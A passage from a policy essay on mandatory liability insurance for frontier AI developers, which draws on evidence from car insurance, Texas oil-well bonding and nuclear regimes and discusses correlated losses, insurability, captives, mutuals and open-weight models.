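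CSIS doubts that the nuclear model suits AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one causes a single, local loss. But tens of thousands of organisations use AI models in millions of business processes. A defect in one popular model could harm many of them at once, while insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year. The government would also find it much harder to certify that an insured event had occurred.

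This is a strong objection to insuring every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to a mandate for a few frontier developers. If the law made only the developer liable, as the nuclear regime does with operators, insurers would have even fewer firms to inspect than they have reactors. But insurers would still find it hard to limit their losses by geography, and a handful of developers would provide only a small pool of premiums to pay for a disaster.

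### What happened when cover became compulsory

American nuclear plants have always had both insurance and a federal regulator, so their record cannot show what compulsory insurance achieves by itself. Car insurance is a better comparison. Twenty-two states had made it compulsory by 1975, and 45 had by 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 to test whether compulsory insurance increased traffic deaths.

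Cohen and Dehejia studied drivers who bought car insurance because a new law required it. Comparing places with many and few insured drivers could mislead, because cautious people may be more likely to buy insurance. They left out states and years with "no-fault" rules, which limit accident victims' right to sue, to avoid mixing the effects of the two policies. They found that traffic deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell, which suggests that insurance made the new policyholders less careful. In a separate analysis, they estimated that no-fault limits on liability raised deaths by about 6 percent.

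The method assumes that the laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured. Cohen and Dehejia expect that people who stayed uninsured also drove more carefully, because they were now breaking the law. That would have saved some lives, so the true moral hazard may be larger than their estimate. Other research is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia report that an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths, and that previous work on no-fault laws had reached conflicting results. *On the Road Again* (2018) agrees with their study, finding that increases in the minimum cover drivers must buy were associated with higher death rates in American states between 1982 and 2006.

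These results should worry supporters of an AI mandate. Car insurers have a huge amount of claims data, and drivers have their own lives to protect, yet insurance still seems to have made driving more dangerous. Supporters could reply that comparisons between states miss insurers' most valuable work, because the safer cars it led to were sold in every state, whether or not the state required insurance. Trout credits insurers with funding crash-test ratings and lobbying for airbags, which helped to cut deaths per mile by 90 percent over the twentieth century.

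Compulsory car insurance mostly covers losses that many drivers could have paid at least part of, so these studies are better evidence against requiring AI developers to insure against small, frequent harms than against requiring them to insure against catastrophes.

Insurance requirements have had better results for pollution. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that leaks from underground storage tanks fell in seven states after tank owners had to buy private liability insurance. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, cautions that the study had only state-level data. Boomhower's own research on Texas oil and gas follows individual companies.

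A 2001 Texas law required all oil and gas producers to post a bond, so that the state could pay to clean up after any that went bankrupt. Most small firms bought a surety bond instead of depositing cash. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when its annual licence came up for renewal. Renewal dates fall throughout the year and depend on when a firm first applied for a licence, so firms could not choose them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

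Many small producers left the industry when the rule arrived, while the largest hardly reacted. Boomhower's online appendix gives these estimates of the share of firms that left, for years running from March to February:

| Producers by size | Left in 2001, before the bond rule | Left in 2002, as it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
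| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The rule also reduced output by about 5 percent on average among the smallest 80 percent of producers. This supports Trout's claim that the cost of coverage can limit how much firms do, at least for small firms.

Safety improved as well. Departing firms abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Such wells can pollute groundwater. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by about 69 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers did not change. Part of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving and larger firms with better records taking over much of their production.

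The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for departures, because they come from comparing the years before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform, and found no sign that a national trend explained the results. No other Texas rule change of the period seemed likely to have caused them either.

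In Texas, requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond made the industry safer by driving out firms that could not pay for the damage they caused. Boomhower warns that bonds may also drive out some responsible firms, because sureties charge fees and demand collateral. A modest bond mattered a great deal to the smallest fifth of producers, because they earned less than about $27,000 a year and plugging a well costs only thousands of dollars. But frontier AI developers have far more money and could cause far more harm. They look more like the large Texas producers, whose behaviour the bond did not noticeably change.

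The bonds were also too small. In 2015 they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2021). Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, puts the current bill for abandoned wells at a record $202 million and finds that taxpayers are bearing a growing share.

Companies can also avoid clean-up costs by selling old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of transfers of American wells between 1992 and 2023. They found that low-earning wells were especially likely to go to firms with low revenue, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model into a company with few assets. A bonding law would therefore need to make the new owner post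 a bond large enough for the risk it takes on.

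## The AI insurance market, smaller firms and open-weight developers

A law that makes developers buy insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and in 2026 many insurers were trying to shed AI risk they already carried. Most of that risk comes from ordinary business policies that cover AI by default because they never mention it. Insurers call this "silent" coverage, and their premiums do not account for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. AIUC, Trout's employer, led that report. Its other authors include Gabriel Weil and staff of insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fathom, though not all of them endorse every claim.

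### What insurers now cover

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, obtained that option but says it has no current plans to use it. The filings are therefore better evidence that insurers are worried than that companies have lost cover, and CSIS's warning that companies will adopt AI more slowly is still a prediction.

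A few specialist insurers, by contrast, do offer AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of AI models at a price based partly on their error rates. These policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, though OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover through the broker Aon.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, to settle one copyright case. It is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). OpenAI also faces claims in the billions. These cases show that insurance falls far short of what developers may owe, but a mandate aimed at catastrophes would not cover copyright disputes. The $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes is a more useful comparison, and it is nearly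 seven times OpenAI's cover. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers, meaning that they will not commit enough money to the risk.

### When one fault harms thousands of customers

Insurers especially fear many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year on average, and its payments exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

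Suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs roughly $1 billion of capital instead of $20 million. If investors want 6 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $60 million a year, six times the expected claims.

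Actual AI use lies between these cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But each company offers several families of models, and most application developers keep a rival's model as a backup. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, which changed the product for a huge number of people at once, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that could disrupt agents from every supplier, though none has yet caused a major loss.

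Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model from ordinary business policies. This protects insurers but leaves their customers exposed, because OpenAI's standard terms cap most of its liability to a business customer at the previous 12 months' fees. The exclusion is also hard to apply because, without detailed logs, nobody may be able to tell whether the model failed or the customer set it up badly.

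If the law required the developer to insure instead, outsiders would all claim against one policy with one limit. The insurer would know the most it could lose, but the limit might be too low to compensate the victims fully. If 10,000 people each lost $1 million, a $2 billion policy would cover 20% of their losses.

### Is AI insurable?

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against the nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) summarises the results and singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as problems.

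| Criterion | The association's concern about generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Hard to judge unless someone tests the AI's output systematically |
| Maximum possible loss (major problem) | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss (major problem) | Misinformation or regulatory fines could make a typical loss very large |
| Loss frequency | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
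| Information asymmetry (major problem) | Insurers struggle to check how risky a customer's AI is |
| Adequate premiums | Small businesses may be unable to afford them |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Society may object to insuring some harmful content |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

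CSIS at one point names loss frequency, instead of average loss, as a failed criterion. The association calls its ratings subjective, and they concern businesses that use generative AI, not frontier model developers. Information may be less of a problem for those developers, because an insurer with only a handful of customers can afford to send specialists to each. But having so few customers makes it much harder to spread the losses.

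Average losses are a problem partly because they combine very different risks. CSIS's examples range from a chatbot's false promise of a refund, which cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, to a dispute over training data, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that courts and insurers should treat such liabilities as separate categories, so that problems with one need not affect the rest. They predict that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did when it went from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion American business.

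Abraham also co-wrote the 2022 critique expressing doubt that insurers make their customers safer. Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that developers will eventually be able to buy cover is compatible with that doubt, because an insurance market can become large and profitable without preventing much harm. Cyber insurance also took about twenty years to mature, a long wait if lawmakers want a mandate soon.

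In response to doubts about data, Weil argues that insurers have never waited for complete loss records. They covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and it can charge more where evidence is thin. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers cannot begin. But an insurer can estimate its maximum loss on a satellite from the satellite's value, and a frontier model has no comparable figure. The insurer has to cap its loss by setting a policy limit, and Weil's examples do not show how high that limit would be.

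Trout and colleagues would use test results, such as how often a system gives false answers, to make up for missing claims data. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a trade commentary published by Insurance Thought Leadership, says such scores vary with the test, the evaluator and the version of the model. The commentator has seen no public demonstration that the scores predict how often claims occur or what they cost, and adds that the data are not independent if the insurer does the testing.

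Weil sees that last arrangement as an advantage, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. That is not always true of the firms now testing AI. Armilla, for instance, is an agency that evaluates models and sells policies, but syndicates at Lloyd's of London back those policies. Weil's argument therefore depends on the syndicates checking Armilla's work, or on Armilla bearing some of the losses.

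For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues sketch a layered system in which private insurers bear the first losses and the government bears the largest. The layers in between could include a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues think private markets could just about handle losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but they regard losses above about $50 billion as almost uninsurable without the government.

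In return for its promise, the government could require developers to adopt security measures and make contributions. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. No private evaluator could produce these scores, and they might make it easier to price the risk of biological attacks. The paper warns, however, that the federal terrorism backstop is a plain subsidy and may have made policyholders less careful.

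The report also predicts that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. Even $2 billion would be 40 times the current top limit for specialist policies. AIUC would benefit if customers and lawmakers believed the forecast.

### What a mandate would cost smaller developers

Insurers who spoke to Trout mentioned annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The table compares that cost with the budgets of three hypothetical developers.

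| Developer | Yearly spending | Premium as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 36% to 60% |
| Challenger close to the frontier | $1 billion | 1.8% to 3% |
| Frontier laboratory | $20 billion | 0.09% to 0.15% |

The premium would probably ruin the start-up but would be a minor expense for the laboratory. Weil argues that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford to insure itself, but this is true only of its richest members. Under Trout's proposal, however, the start-up would probably not need the policy, because the mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers. The challenger is the more relevant case. A cost of 2 or 3 percent seems unlikely to stop it, but difficulty finding an insurer might.

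No AI insurance mandate exists yet, so claims about how one would affect competition are predictions. The Texas bonding rule drove out many small oil and gas producers. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 business insurance customers, over 70 percent of medium-sized and large firms said they would pay at least 10 percent more for cover that included generative AI, compared with under 40 percent of the smallest firms. But the survey covered voluntary insurance for firms that use AI, not mandatory insurance for developers, and the Geneva Association advises caution in interpreting the answers.

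An insurance or bonding requirement is partly meant to keep out firms that could never pay for the harm they risk causing. Small firms have a stronger objection to costs that do not depend on risk than to being excluded for that reason. If an insurer spends $2 million examining each developer and passes on the cost, that adds 4 percent to the spending of a start-up with a $50 million budget and 0.01 percent to that of a laboratory with a $20 billion budget.

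Large developers can also use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. The parent company puts capital into the captive, pays it premiums, and keeps whatever does not go to claimants. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored them. A captive works much like a cash bond, since it makes money available for victims but gives no outsider a stake in checking the developer. A start-up without $300 million to set aside would have to buy insurance at the market price.

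Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company can build a dangerous model. The threshold for exemption should therefore depend on computing power or the model's abilities rather than on revenue. Any threshold would give companies just below it a reason to stay there.

Another option is to require less cover from developers whose models get less use. Weil's plan allows this, because the government would set different minimums for different circumstances. A developer with a hundredth of a large rival's usage might need $3 million of cover, costing $180,000 to $300,000 a year, instead of $300 million. Tying cover to usage makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad financial advice, but much less sense for a biological attack, which might need only one user.

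Banning captives would make large developers face the same outside scrutiny as small ones. But it would also send the richest companies into a market that already has too little capacity, where they could outbid smaller developers for cover. A ban might therefore hurt start-ups unless the supply of cover also increased.

Trout's answer is a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. If five developers each put in $400 million, they would have $2 billion ready for a disaster at any one of them. Alone, each would need the full $2 billion. This works unless two members have disasters close together. The mutual is more worrying for newcomers, who would need approval from an insurer owned by their established rivals. Those rivals could reject a safe competitor or demand a joining fee that it could not pay. The law could force the mutual to accept everyone, but then it could not refuse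 a dangerous developer. Letting rejected applicants appeal to an independent body would probably be a better compromise.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, and its insurer can require it to do so. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of this control. Other people can remove the model's safeguards, which is one reason the Geneva Association considers open models especially hard for insurers to check.

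Open-weight developers also have trouble passing on the cost. A company with 30 million paying users could cover a $30 million premium by charging each an extra dollar a year, but a university that gives its model away has nobody to charge. However, some open-weight developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, are large businesses that could afford the premium.

Weil wants a reassessment before an open release, which would let the insurer object or raise its price while the developer can still change its mind. But people may misuse copies of the model many years later, and Weil's proposed policies last one year. If the developer has closed or stopped buying insurance by then, there may be no policy to pay the victims. The law could require developers to buy several years of cover at release. At the rates Trout heard, five years of $300 million cover would cost $90 million to $150 million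 before any discount for paying early, and few non-profit developers could raise that.

Lawmakers could instead put the duty on companies that host open models or build products with them. Hosts can monitor use, charge for it and remove a model. Trout and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud services on which AI agents run, so a duty on hosts could cover a lot of ordinary use through a few rich companies. It would not cover anyone who ran a copy on their own computers, as a careful criminal probably would.

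American hosts could also refuse uninsured foreign models, whose developers may be beyond the reach of an American mandate. Shipping offers a partial precedent. Afroze, who writes about insuring AI agents, draws inspiration from the mutuals through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without this kind of insurance, wherever they come from. CSIS recounts that Iran's exports plummeted in 2012 when American and European sanctions cut off cover for tankers carrying its oil. But uninsured models would be harder to keep out than tankers, which have to dock somewhere, because anyone can download a model from a foreign website.

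A mandate that reached only American developers might shift open-weight development abroad. Trout and colleagues think wider use of open models could reduce dependence on the three main suppliers, so a mandate that left businesses with fewer models to choose from could also make correlated losses worse.

Supporters of a mandate could reply that a release no insurer will cover is probably too dangerous. Weil similarly argues that if an AI company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working. A refusal is useful evidence when an insurer has examined the model and found a specific danger, but much weaker evidence when the insurer excludes all AI, as W.R. Berkley's wording would, because that exclusion applies to harmless and dangerous models alike.

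Even an accurate premium can stop a worthwhile release if the developer gives the model away. Suppose an open model is worth $100 million a year to its users, causes $10 million of harm in an average year, and costs $18 million a year to insure. The public would gain from the release, but a developer with no income from the model could not pay. A government grant towards the premium would solve this, and the insurer would still decide whether the model was safe enough to cover.
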